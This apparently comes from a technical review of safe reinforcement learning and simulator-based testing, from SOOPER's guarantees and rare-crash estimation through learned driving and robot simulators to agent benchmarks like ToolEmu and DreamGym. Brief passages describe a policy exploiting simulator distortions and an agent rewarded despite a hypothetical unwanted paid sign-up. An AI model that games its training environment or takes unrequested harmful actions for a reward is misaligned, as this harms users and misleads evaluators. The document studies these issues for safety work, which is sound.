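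The noise is in the denominator because the proof depends on how much two bell curves overlap. When there is little noise, the curves are narrow, so a tiny prediction error separates them almost completely. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues chose λ themselves. They tried several values on one task, and with larger values the agent stayed within the limit more reliably but earned less reward.

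### Imagined runs that end at the switch

SOOPER trains the new policy on imagined rollouts in the learned model. An imagined rollout ends when Φ reaches the limit, which is when the known-safe policy would take over on the real system. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the return the known-safe policy would collect from there.

Suppose an aggressive route would trigger the switch halfway, after which the cautious policy would earn a reward of 20. A slightly slower route avoids the switch and earns 35 over the same stretch. The agent learns to take the slower route without a separate penalty for cost. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one that standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve.

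When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings on two tasks, the agent could not learn that its actions triggered the switch to the known-safe policy, and it kept incurring high costs. With the early endings, the known-safe policy had to take over less and less often.

The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. In MOPO, uncertainty lowers the reward because the agent cannot collect more data. SOOPER can collect more data, and it needs to because the best policy may be safe in reality but look too risky under the current model. An agent that only pursued reward might never gather the data to show that this policy is safe. SOOPER therefore raises its estimates of both reward and cost where the model is uncertain.

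### What the theorem covers

The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1-δ, the combination of new and known-safe policy has an expected cost within the limit in every run of training. It rests on these assumptions:

- The environment adds independent random disturbances to each next state. They follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere.
- The dynamics, reward and cost are all smooth, with known constants that limit how fast each can change. Cost and reward also have known maximum values.
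- The true dynamics fit the chosen kernel, with a known bound B on their complexity.
- The model is calibrated in the strict sense.
- A known-safe policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, its expected future cost is also no higher than that of the best safe policy.
- Each run starts afresh from the same distribution of starting states.

The main proof also takes the cost and reward functions as known, but Wendl and colleagues sketch an extension to learned ones.

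The rule allows the new policy to act only after checking that the known-safe policy could take over afterwards without exceeding the cost limit. So if the rule rejects the next action, the known-safe policy can still take over within that limit.

The argument has a gap when the next state is random. The check limits the average cost over possible next states, but the proof assumes the limit holds for the state that actually occurs, which may be worse than average. Suppose the limit is 10 and a proposed action is equally likely to lead to a good state or a bad one. The known-safe policy would incur no further cost from the good state and 19 from the bad one. The average is 9.5, so the rule allows the action.

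The run costs 19 after bad luck, but after good luck the cost so far is still zero, and the rule lets the new policy incur almost 10. The average over both cases can therefore approach 14.5, even with a perfect model. This excess is small if chance has little influence on the remaining cost, and the measured average costs in the published experiments stayed within the limit. A stricter rule could require the check to hold for nearly every possible next state.

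In a second theorem, Wendl and colleagues bound the reward that SOOPER loses while it learns. Its total shortfall from the best safe policy over N runs grows at most in proportion to Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics and itself grows slowly with N. If Γ stayed constant, 100 times as many runs would cut the bound on the average shortfall to a tenth. The bound on the average shrinks only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which holds for very smooth dynamics but not for every kernel.

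### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, in which the agent moved from a training simulator to a second one with different physics. They trained the known-safe policies with SPiDR. The comparison included SAILR, an older method that also hands control to a backup policy, and two standard algorithms for CMDPs that give no guarantee during learning. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and estimated costs from batches of 128 runs.

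SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task it also earned at least about as much reward as any other method that kept to the limit.

Further tests varied the conditions:

- Camera images. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, SOOPER received three small grey images instead of exact positions. It stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible reward.
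- Recorded data only. The known-safe policy came from 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task, without a simulator. SOOPER again kept to the limit and outperformed the other methods.
- Disturbed actions. The researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. These errors break the theorem's assumption about noise, but SOOPER still met the limit.
- A harder goal. They halved the radius of the target in the navigation task, from 0.3 to 0.15. A policy trained on the larger target served as the known-safe policy and also as the starting point for learning. A backup policy that simply braked kept the robot safe too, but learning was slower. Agents that had to learn the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 runs.

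A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, as in one of SPiDR's hardware tests. The obstacles here were three tyres, and the car received 60 commands a second. The known-safe policy came from a simulator, and SOOPER then learned on the car. At the end of training, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the known-safe policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit at every stage.

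In a second version, the known-safe policy came from 25,000 recorded steps on the real car, roughly ten minutes of data. SOOPER again improved on this policy while staying within the cost limit. However, a policy trained in a simulator had collected the data, so the experiment still depended indirectly on a simulator.

Each hardware experiment used five seeds. Even if all five training runs stayed within the limit throughout, the true chance of a run exceeding it could be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The experiments show that SOOPER can improve a policy on a real machine without obvious problems, but they cannot confirm a small δ.

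### Do the assumptions hold on a real machine?

The smoothness assumption does not hold for the race car or the navigation tasks, because their costs jump at the edge of an obstacle or hazard, as SPiDR's costs did.

Data cannot confirm the constant, even where the dynamics are smooth. If the car behaves well at throttle settings of 0.50 and 0.60, its wheels may still lose their grip in a narrow range in between, and only the assumption rules this out. In the earlier example, if a throttle change of 0.01 shifted the car's path by 3 centimetres instead of 1, a throttle of 0.53 could already lead to a collision. An engineer can derive a constant from the physics of a motor or a spring, but probably not for a gripper that touches objects of unknown shape.

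Calibration is the hardest condition to meet with neural networks. SOOPER's practical version measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of a group of networks differ, and Wendl and colleagues report that these estimates were reliable in their tests. But the networks can all make the same wrong prediction, and the theorem requires a correct margin for every state and action. Designers can widen the margins until they fit held-out data, but that data covers only situations the known-safe policy has visited, and SOOPER gives its new policy a bonus for visiting others.

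The condition on the known-safe policy is also demanding because the policy may take over in states that it would never have reached by itself, such as halfway through a fast turn. If it performs badly there, Q should be high, so SOOPER hands over earlier and stays safe but earns less reward. In the example with a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 6, suppose the best policy would incur 3 more, but the known-safe policy would incur 5. SOOPER has to switch even with a perfect model, and never learns to drive as well as it safely could. The assumption about every state rules out this case.

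In practice, Q itself comes from the learned model. A model with no data on fast turns might predict that the known-safe policy will recover when it will actually skid. The pre-deployment tests that Dejavu uses would help little here, because they need recordings in which the known-safe policy takes similar actions.

### What restarts do in the proofs

In SOOPER's theory, each restart renews the cost limit, so 200 training runs with a limit of 10 may incur an expected total of 2,000. Restarts also make the runs comparable, because every policy starts under the same conditions. Finally, the consequences of one run don't carry over to the next in the theory, so a car that hits a tyre begins the next run undamaged.

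Resetting a real machine means repairing any damage as well as returning it to its starting position. Damage such as a bent axle changes the dynamics, and the model may then no longer be calibrated. The machine also has to return to the start in the real world, and the theorem does not cover anything that goes wrong on the way.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues remove the need for manual resets in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2025). Their method plans ahead and, according to Wendl and colleagues, ensures that the agent can always return to a safe state without a person's help.

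This suits a drone that can fly back to a known hovering position, but the method has to rule out actions with no way back. It would stop a robot from putting a letter through a letterbox, which is harmless but can't be undone. Wendl and colleagues also consider methods of this type hard to scale to systems with many state variables. They say that learning from one unbroken stream of experience is still an open problem for their own approach.

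### Dyna-SAuR and its hundredfold reduction in failures

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) give up formal guarantees to protect more complicated robots. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, needs a definition of failure and an initial set of recordings. It trains a safety filter inside a learned model, along with a task policy.

The filter is trained on imagined runs. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the robot stays safe and the model's uncertainty stays low. If either condition fails, it receives −100 and the run ends. It is also penalized slightly for restricting the policy more than necessary. In the real environment, the filter divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones. If the policy chooses a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one.

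Dyna-SAuR retrains the model on all the data after every 40,000 real steps. The region where the model's uncertainty is low grows, so the next filter can permit more actions. This resembles ActSafe's growing set of policies, but no theorem guarantees that the filter is correct.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks with ten seeds each. In one, a cart had to move to a goal while balancing a pole. In the other, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables had to walk fast without tilting its body too far. Across both tasks, they report at least 100 times fewer failures during training than with the other methods. They show the totals as curves on a logarithmic scale, and state that Dyna-SAuR failed at most once on the cart task.

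The factor needs context because one of the three other methods ignores safety altogether and another, PPO-Lagrangian, only tries to keep failures low on average. Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward of the safe methods on the cart task. On the walking task, it earned about as much as PPO-Lagrangian, and its performance was good from the start but hardly improved. Eisele and colleagues conclude that their method does not yet expand the confident region efficiently when there are many state variables.

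The totals also leave out any early failures, because the researchers began counting only after Dyna-SAuR had received recordings of 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walking robot. They allowed the other methods the same number of practice steps, so the comparison is even-handed. The walking recordings came from a partly trained agent that had itself learned by trial and error.

The researchers replaced every second action with a random one to make the recordings informative. At 50 steps a second, a physical robot would need 22 hours to record 4 million steps, and it would have to survive the random actions without a filter.

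## Testing driverless cars in engineered and learned simulators

Most of the methods so far try to make a policy safe. A developer of driverless cars also has to measure how safe the finished policy is, and crashes may be too rare to do this by counting them. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, cite an estimate that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. The developer would have to repeat this driving after a software update, because the update changes the policy.

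Crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, but they are as rare as crashes on the road. If a policy crashes in one run in a million, there is only a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing a crash in 6,000 runs.

Nobody can prove that a driverless car always drives correctly, because nobody can say exactly what "correctly" means. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. The paper therefore aims to estimate the probability of a dangerous event in ordinary traffic instead.

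### Branching from the runs that come closest to a crash

Multilevel splitting estimates such a probability in stages. According to Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, it goes back to the 1950s, when researchers used it to study particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules. In a driving simulator that can save its state, it works like this:

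1. Simulate 1,000 drives and score each by how close it came to a crash, for example by its smallest gap to another vehicle.
2. Set a threshold that the riskiest 100 drives crossed, and discard the other 900.
3. Go back to the saved moments at which the 100 drives first crossed the threshold. Start 1,000 new runs from these moments, with fresh random events.
4. Repeat with a stricter threshold each time, until crossing it means a crash.

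The estimated crash probability is the product of the fractions of runs that passed each stage. Go-Explore also restores promising states, but it does so to find a successful run, however unlikely, and doesn't track the probability of passing each stage as splitting does.

Suppose the true crash probability is one in a million, and the thresholds divide it into six stages of one in ten. For N independent runs and an event of probability p, the relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate as a share of the true value, is

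relative error = √((1 − p)/(N × p))

With 1,000 runs and p = 0.1, the square of this error is 0.009. The squares for the six stages add up to about 0.054, so the relative error of the product is about 23 per cent. This takes 6,000 runs, most of them partial, while direct simulation needs about 18.5 million for the same precision.

The advantage grows as crashes become rarer. For a crash probability of one in a billion, nine stages of 1,500 runs each, or 13,500 runs in total, keep the error at 23 per cent. Direct simulation would need 18.5 billion runs for the same error.

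These figures are for an ideal case in which the runs at each stage are independent and the stages are equally hard. Cérou and Guyader explain that equally hard stages give the smallest error, and prove that when the number of runs is large, thresholds chosen along the way, as in step 2, give as precise an estimate as the best fixed ones. Independence is harder to achieve, because runs that branch from the same moment share a history, and by the last stage most of them may descend from a few early drives.

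Splitting, like any search for disasters, also needs warning signs to guide it toward a crash, and there are almost none when a child steps out from behind a parked van.

### Splitting in two driving simulators

In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) tested the method on a four-second motorway lane change. The only randomness came from errors in the car's perception, which they simulated with a statistical model of a real obstacle detector. They used four rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic that other researchers had already written in a formal language, which makes it possible to measure how narrowly a run keeps or breaks each rule. The algorithm started with 250 runs and repeatedly replaced the 25 safest with branches from the rest.

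The table gives the estimated percentage of runs that break each rule. The last column serves as the reference.

| Traffic rule | 250 direct runs | Splitting | 100,000 direct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0 | 0.035 | 0.0048 |

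Splitting gave usable estimates for the first three rules, but its estimate for the rarest was seven times too high. The comparison with 250 direct runs also favours splitting, because the algorithm needs about 53 rounds and more than 1,300 branches to reach a probability of 0.36 per cent if it drops a tenth of the runs each round. Its estimates for the rule with that probability varied by 0.34 percentage points between repetitions. If this figure is a standard deviation, about 300 direct runs would have been equally precise.

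Importance sampling, the reweighting technique behind Dejavu, is the main alternative to splitting. The tester makes failures more common in the simulator, then corrects for this with weights. In the same experiment, a version that learned which perception errors to favour estimated the probability of holding up traffic at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 0.0036. It had concentrated on a few very unlikely ways of breaking the rule. Splitting doesn't require guessing what failures look like, and it also works better with many random quantities, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

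Norden and colleagues applied splitting to openpilot, comma.ai's commercial driver-assistance system. They connected it to CARLA, an engineered driving simulator, where it drove on a motorway with five other cars for up to ten seconds at a time. Their version of splitting makes small changes to the weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour, then runs the scene again from the beginning rather than branching from the middle of a run.

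They counted a run as a failure if the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision, which happened in about one run in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. With the same number of runs, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to ten times compared with direct simulation. In the ideal case, four stages, each with a one in ten chance of being reached from the one before, would reduce it about seventyfold. Direct simulation was more efficient for events more common than about one in a thousand, which fits the modest results on the lane change.

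The individual failures are at least as useful to an engineer as the failure rate. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software made poor use of this warning and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have found the fault.

The rate of one failure per 1,250 miles is less informative about real openpilot cars, because most of them also had radar, which CARLA could not simulate, and a system that monitors the driver's attention, which the test left out. Norden and colleagues stress that their estimate is unbiased only if the simulated traffic and images are realistic, and that no search algorithm can correct for a poor simulator.

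### Searching for the most likely crash

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. A reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It receives a reward for causing a crash and loses reward for improbable disturbances. It therefore gets more reward for a crash with a pedestrian who hesitates and then crosses than for one with a pedestrian who sprints at the car from behind a wall.

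This gives engineers a realistic fault to fix, but not a crash rate. Suppose the most likely crash has a probability of one in ten million, and 1,000 other kinds have a probability of one in 20 million each. Together, the others have a probability of about one in 20,000, so fixing the most likely crash would hardly change the total.

### The Waymo World Model

Both experiments used engineered simulators. In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, announced a learned simulator called the World Model. Waymo (2026) built it on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. According to *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Genie 3 responds in real time at 24 frames per second and keeps a scene consistent for minutes.

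Waymo trained the model further to generate what its cars' sensors would record. The output includes camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- Driving actions. They can replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.
- Layout. They can move other road users, redraw the road or change the traffic lights.
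- Text. They can change the weather or the time of day, or ask for an entirely new scene.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded at the same place. A more efficient version generates longer scenes, such as a car negotiating a narrow lane.

Waymo says the model is meant to prepare its driving software for situations that are almost impossible to record in large numbers, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a lorry facing the wrong way or an elephant. The company also describes the generated scenes as a more rigorous safety benchmark. The announcement gives no figures on how closely the generated sensor data or the car's behaviour in the generated scenes match those on real roads.

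### A steering policy trained in a learned simulator

Waymo's model is a general tool for many kinds of tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes such tools from world models used to train one driving policy. comma.ai has built a model of the second kind for openpilot and published more measurements of it.

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on 400,000 one-minute driving videos. It predicts the next camera image from the last two seconds of images and the car's movements. During training, it also receives a one-second clip from later in the same recording. It uses this clip to predict how a human driver would get from the current position, even a bad one, to where the recorded car ended up. The steering policy learns to imitate these corrections without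 the clip.

The researchers compared this policy with one trained only to imitate recordings and a third trained in a "reprojective" simulator, which redraws recorded images from a slightly different position. They then tested all three in MetaDrive, an engineered simulator that none had trained in.

| Training | Error in predicting recorded driving | Settled into a good lane position | Completed a lane change |
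|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings alone | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Reprojective simulator | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Learned world model | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The policy that best predicted the recorded driving was by far the worst at steering. A test on recordings puts the car back on the human driver's path at every step, so small errors never build up. A tester therefore needs a simulator in which the policy's actions determine what it sees next.

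The reprojective simulator did as well as the world model here, but it is more limited. Its images become distorted if the car moves more than about four metres from the recorded path, and other drivers don't react when the car swerves towards them. The policy also learned to infer its own position from the distortions, a case of model exploitation. comma.ai countered this by restricting how much information the policy could extract from each image.

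Both policies were then tested in real cars. Over about two months, 500 users made 40,026 trips with the version trained in the world model, and the system was switched on for 52 per cent of the distance, compared with 48 per cent for the reprojective version. These figures show that people found the steering useful, but they don't measure safety, because a driver supervised the system throughout, a conventional cruise control handled the speed, and the published results do not include crashes or emergency interventions.

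comma.ai also checked whether the world model responds correctly to steering. In 1,500 simulated runs, the researchers commanded a sideways shift of half a metre and measured the shift in the generated images. The car moved in the right direction, but less than half a metre. A developer who used this model to test for lane departures would probably miss some.

The clip from the future would cause a bigger problem in a safety test, because the generated scenes change to fit it. For example, a traffic light may turn green because the recorded car later drove through. Recordings of normal driving nearly always end without a crash, so a simulator that guides each scene towards such an ending would make the policy look safer than it is. This guidance is useful for teaching recovery, but a model that uses it can't estimate a crash rate.

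### Robot policies tested in generated video

The most detailed comparison between a learned simulator and reality comes from robotics. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. The model receives the current images and the robot's planned movements, and generates what the robot's four cameras would show.

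The researchers ran eight policies in the model and on physical robots, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The study included more than 1,600 physical trials, counting later tests in altered scenes. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

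The researchers then tested the best policy in scenes changed in one of four ways: a new background, a small distracting object, a large distracting object, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would cause the most trouble and the distracting objects the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. With so few conditions, this correlation is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

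A second measure shows how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes were. It compares each condition with those that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate. The average of these differences was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the conditions that the simulator misordered had similar real success rates.

Neither measure shows whether the predicted rates are right. A simulator that halved every success rate would have a perfect correlation and a perfect ranking. A developer could still use it to choose between two policies, but would need accurate rates to check a cost limit or estimate a crash rate. The predicted rates were too low here, but the models in *World Models Dream of Success* predicted success for most of the actions that failed in reality, so developers can't assume that a learned simulator will underestimate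 success.

The researchers also added hazards to the simulator's images to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors lying on it. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, and the physical robot made the same mistakes. The simulator can therefore reveal real faults, but the researchers confirmed only selected failures, so this test doesn't show how many faults it misses.

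### The model's crash rate and the real one

A developer can run multilevel splitting in a learned model, since a program can save and restore the model's state. With enough runs, the estimate approaches the crash rate in the model, which may be very different from the real rate.

Suppose a car would crash in one real run in a million, but in one simulated run in 100,000 the model makes a lorry suddenly appear right in front of it. This kind of error is realistic, since Choromanski and colleagues saw objects appear spontaneously in their videos. Splitting concentrates on the runs closest to a crash, so it finds these lorries and puts the crash rate at about 11 in a million. If the model instead lacks a real hazard, such as black ice, the estimate is too low. More runs reduce the random error in these estimates but don't correct the bias.

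Estimating the probability of a rare event also requires an extremely accurate model. Suppose a model gives a crash probability of one in a million. If we know only how much probability the model misplaces over a whole run, that amount must be well below one in a million before we can infer much about the real crash probability from the estimate.

Scenes that an engineer requests by text raise a separate difficulty, because the request determines how often they appear. The contribution of elephants to the real crash rate is

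crashes per mile = elephant encounters per mile × probability of a crash in an encounter

Generated videos of a car meeting an elephant can't be used to estimate how often this happens on real roads, and the crash rate depends on that frequency. Suppose the policy crashes in 20 per cent of generated encounters. This would add one crash per 50 million miles if a car meets an elephant once in 10 million miles, but only one per 5 billion if it meets one once in a billion miles.

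Road records can at least put an upper bound on the first factor, the encounter rate. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver when the company announced its model. If they had never met an elephant over that distance, the encounter rate would be at most about one in 67 million miles, at 95 per cent confidence, and elephants would add at most one crash per 333 million miles. That calculation still takes from the model the figure of 20 per cent of encounters ending in a crash, which could be wrong if real elephants move differently from generated ones. The small risks from many kinds of rare scene also add up.

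### What road data can confirm

A developer can test a learned simulator by replaying recorded drives in it and comparing the generated images with the recorded ones. Like any test on logged data, this covers only the actions that the recorded driver took, but a main reason for having a simulator is to try other actions. comma.ai's half-metre test partly addresses this limitation, because it checks at least the geometry of an action that nobody took.

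Road data can also test the early stages of a splitting estimate. Suppose the simulator gives a crash probability of one in a million for a certain junction, in six stages of one in ten, and the developer has records of 100,000 real drives through it with the same policy. If the simulator is right, about 10,000 of those drives should have crossed the first threshold, 1,000 the second, 100 the third, 10 the fourth and one the fifth, and there will probably be no crash. The first three numbers are large enough for a good comparison. Road data can support the estimate down to about one in 1,000 or 10,000, and the rest depends on the simulator.

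To confirm a very low crash rate directly, a developer has to drive the huge distances that simulation was meant to replace. It takes about 300 million miles without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy crashes less than once in 100 million miles. A new version of the policy may behave differently, so the old version's driving record is weaker evidence about the new one.

A simulated test is also of little use if the simulator has the same blind spots as the policy, as Wang and colleagues warn. Genie 3 should help because it learned from a much wider range of videos than one company's driving records contain. But a video of a tornado doesn't contain lidar data, so Waymo's model has to infer what the lidar would measure.

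### Scenes that no engineered simulator covers

Developers of learned simulators argue that without them, there would often be no way to run a test. Somebody has to build every object in an engineered simulation of a cluttered kitchen. Choromanski and colleagues point out that soft objects and people are especially hard to simulate, and that matching the look of the real scene can take months. Innes and Ramamoorthy had to replace the car's lidar software with a statistical model because most simulators can't generate realistic sensor data.

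Waymo similarly argues that simulators that reconstruct a recorded street break down when the simulated car takes a very different route, because the recording doesn't show what was there. It says a generative model can fill in the missing parts. The result may look convincing and still be wrong, for example if the model shows an empty side street where there was a cyclist.

The argument is strong when the purpose is to find faults. If a policy hits a generated pedestrian, engineers can repeat the scene on a closed track with a dummy, as Choromanski and colleagues did with their props. If it was a false alarm, they have only run an unnecessary test. The argument is weaker when a policy passes, because the model may have left out whatever would have caused a crash. Engineers also can't recreate a tornado on a test track, so they can't confirm a good result in a generated one.

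## Software agents between sandboxes, simulated tools and live services

Developers of software agents can return a computer to an earlier state, which developers of driverless cars can't do with a real road. A software agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by clicking through websites, running commands or calling other programs. It can work inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a complete computer. A snapshot stores the contents of the virtual machine's disk and memory, so loading it restores every file and open window. Engineers can also start many copies from the same snapshot. Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, offer much of this using fewer computing resources.

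If an agent deletes the wrong folder in a virtual machine, the tester can restore it by loading a snapshot. Tasks that stay inside the machine also have hardly any sim-to-real gap, because the test can run the same software the agent will later use.

### Where restoration ends

A snapshot covers only what is inside the machine. Many useful tasks change something outside it:

- Messages. The recipient keeps an email after the sender's machine has returned to an earlier state.
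- Payments. A refund is a second transaction, and the recipient may refuse it.
- Published software. The author can withdraw a package, but this does not remove it from the computers that have already installed it.
- Other people's servers. Only their owners can restore them, if they have a backup.

Gu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that a single shopping site offers many actions that are hard to undo, including placing an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings.

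Restoring only one side can cause new mistakes. Suppose an agent pays a £500 invoice at 10:02, and the tester then loads a snapshot from 10:00. The agent's records now show the invoice as unpaid, but the bank's records show the payment, so the agent will probably pay again if it continues. SafeLoop had a similar limit, since it could move a robot's arm back but not the cup the arm had knocked over.

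Developers can train or test an agent in three main settings.

| Setting | What responds to the agent | What the tester can restore | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed sandbox | Real software on isolated machines | Everything inside the sandbox | Somebody has to install and maintain every service |
| Imitated tools | A language model or a simple program that makes up the replies | Everything | The replies may differ from those of the real service |
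| Live services | The real service | Only the agent's own machine | Mistakes affect other people |

A language model that imitates tools is a kind of world model. Developers have used such models to look for risky behaviour, train agents and check an action before an agent takes it.

### ToolEmu and the search for risky behaviour

ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) was an early system that used imitated tools to find risky behaviour in agents. If an agent orders a bank transfer, for example, the order goes to a language model instead of a bank. The model writes a reply that the bank's software might give, such as a confirmation with the new balance, and the agent continues from there. Testers can therefore test agents on tools for which nobody has built a sandbox.

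The simulated tools' replies are not always realistic. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 31.2 per cent from Ruan and colleagues' work. If this is the share of reported failures that were not genuine, about 31 of every 100 reports an engineer follows up will be false alarms. The rate doesn't measure how many genuine failures the simulation misses.

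Less realistic tests may miss failures. The same survey of benchmarks grades tests by realism, from recorded logs to live services, and finds that among tests of similar risks, the more realistic ones consistently report more unsafe behaviour. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so realism may not explain the whole difference.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a current system of this type, generates its test scenarios automatically. Each scenario lists the tools it needs by role, such as tools for observation, for safe actions, for risky actions that cross a boundary, and for high-impact actions that might follow. The simulated tools record what the agent has done, so their later replies can reflect it. None of them contacts a real service or uses real credentials.

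### DreamGym and training on made-up experience

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, use a language model to provide training experience. In their system, DreamGym, a world model with eight billion parameters takes the place of the website:

1. The agent reads a short text description of the current page and chooses an action.
2. DreamGym looks up similar steps from earlier runs.
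3. Using these examples, the task and the history of the run, the world model reasons in writing about what the action would do. It then describes the next page.
4. At the end of the run, the world model gives a reward of 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise.

The same model creates new tasks by varying those that the agent completes only some of the time. DreamGym identifies these tasks by the variance of their rewards across runs. If 4 of 8 runs succeed, the variance is 0.25, the maximum. If all 8 succeed, it is 0, and the agent has little left to learn from the task.

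Chen and colleagues tested DreamGym on a simulated shop (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and working copies of several types of website (WebArena). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three language models they trained as agents with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. "Real" steps are those taken in the benchmark itself.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
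|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| DreamGym only | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

Training in DreamGym worked about as well as training in the real environment for shopping, somewhat worse for household tasks and better for WebArena. Adding a few steps in the real environment gave the best results for shopping and household tasks.

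Chen and colleagues write that agents trained purely in DreamGym exceeded 30 per cent success on WebArena, but the success rates they report range from 9.1 to 14.5 per cent. They also claim an improvement of over 30 per cent on all earlier methods, which fits the figures if it means relative improvement. The test has only 165 tasks, so for one of the three models the lead over ordinary GRPO training was five tasks, with 15 completed instead of 10.

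Ordinary training was also at a disadvantage on WebArena. Chen and colleagues managed to run only four servers, which allowed four sessions at a time, and had to restart them by hand after each pass through the tasks. Some runs failed to execute properly, and WebArena's scoring program misjudged some tasks. Software that is easy to copy in principle can still be hard to run at scale, which is a good practical reason to use an imitation.

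Chen and colleagues list DreamGym's use of real data as zero, but that figure leaves out the recordings used to train its world model. For WebArena, they trained it on 4,800 recorded runs, including successful runs by leading agents on a public leaderboard. At about ten steps per run, that is about 48,000 real steps.

### What DreamGym's theorem promises

Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves in the real environment. It is the estimated improvement in the imitation, minus a penalty for large changes to the policy, minus

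2 × (ε_R/(1-γ) + 2γ × R_max × ε_P/(1-γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward, ε_P is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces, and R_max is the highest reward per step. If γ = 0.9, which suits tasks of about ten steps, R_max = 1, ε_R = 0 and ε_P = 0.001, the last term is 0.36. Completing a task is worth at most 1, so the agent's success rate in the imitation must rise by more than 36 percentage points before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the real environment.

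This formula uses the largest errors over all pages and actions, whereas the simulation lemma used an average. If the model confidently predicts the wrong page for even one click, ε_P is 1 and the guarantee is useless.

The theorem also concerns only reward. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent can learn from an unrealistic environment as long as the experience is varied, informative and causally consistent. Their results support this for completing tasks, but they did not measure harm. An agent that buys the right shoes gets a reward of 1 even if it also signs the customer up for a paid membership. DreamGym's page descriptions leave out details that seem irrelevant to the task, and a pre-ticked membership box might be one of them.

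### WebDreamer and looking one click ahead

A world model can also check an action just before the agent takes it. WebDreamer, the system that Gu and colleagues built, works like this:

1. A language model proposes several actions and drops those that seem irrelevant.
2. The world model, which is also a language model, describes how the page would change after each remaining action.
3. A language model gives each prediction 1 point if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on the right track, and 0 otherwise. WebDreamer averages several such scores.
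4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score on the real page, then starts again.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on one sandbox benchmark and two sets of live websites. The "reactive" agent acts without looking ahead. Tree search tries out actions in the sandbox and goes back if they don't work.

| Method | VisualWebArena (sandbox) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | Mind2Web-Live (live) |
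|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer with a smaller, specially trained model | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

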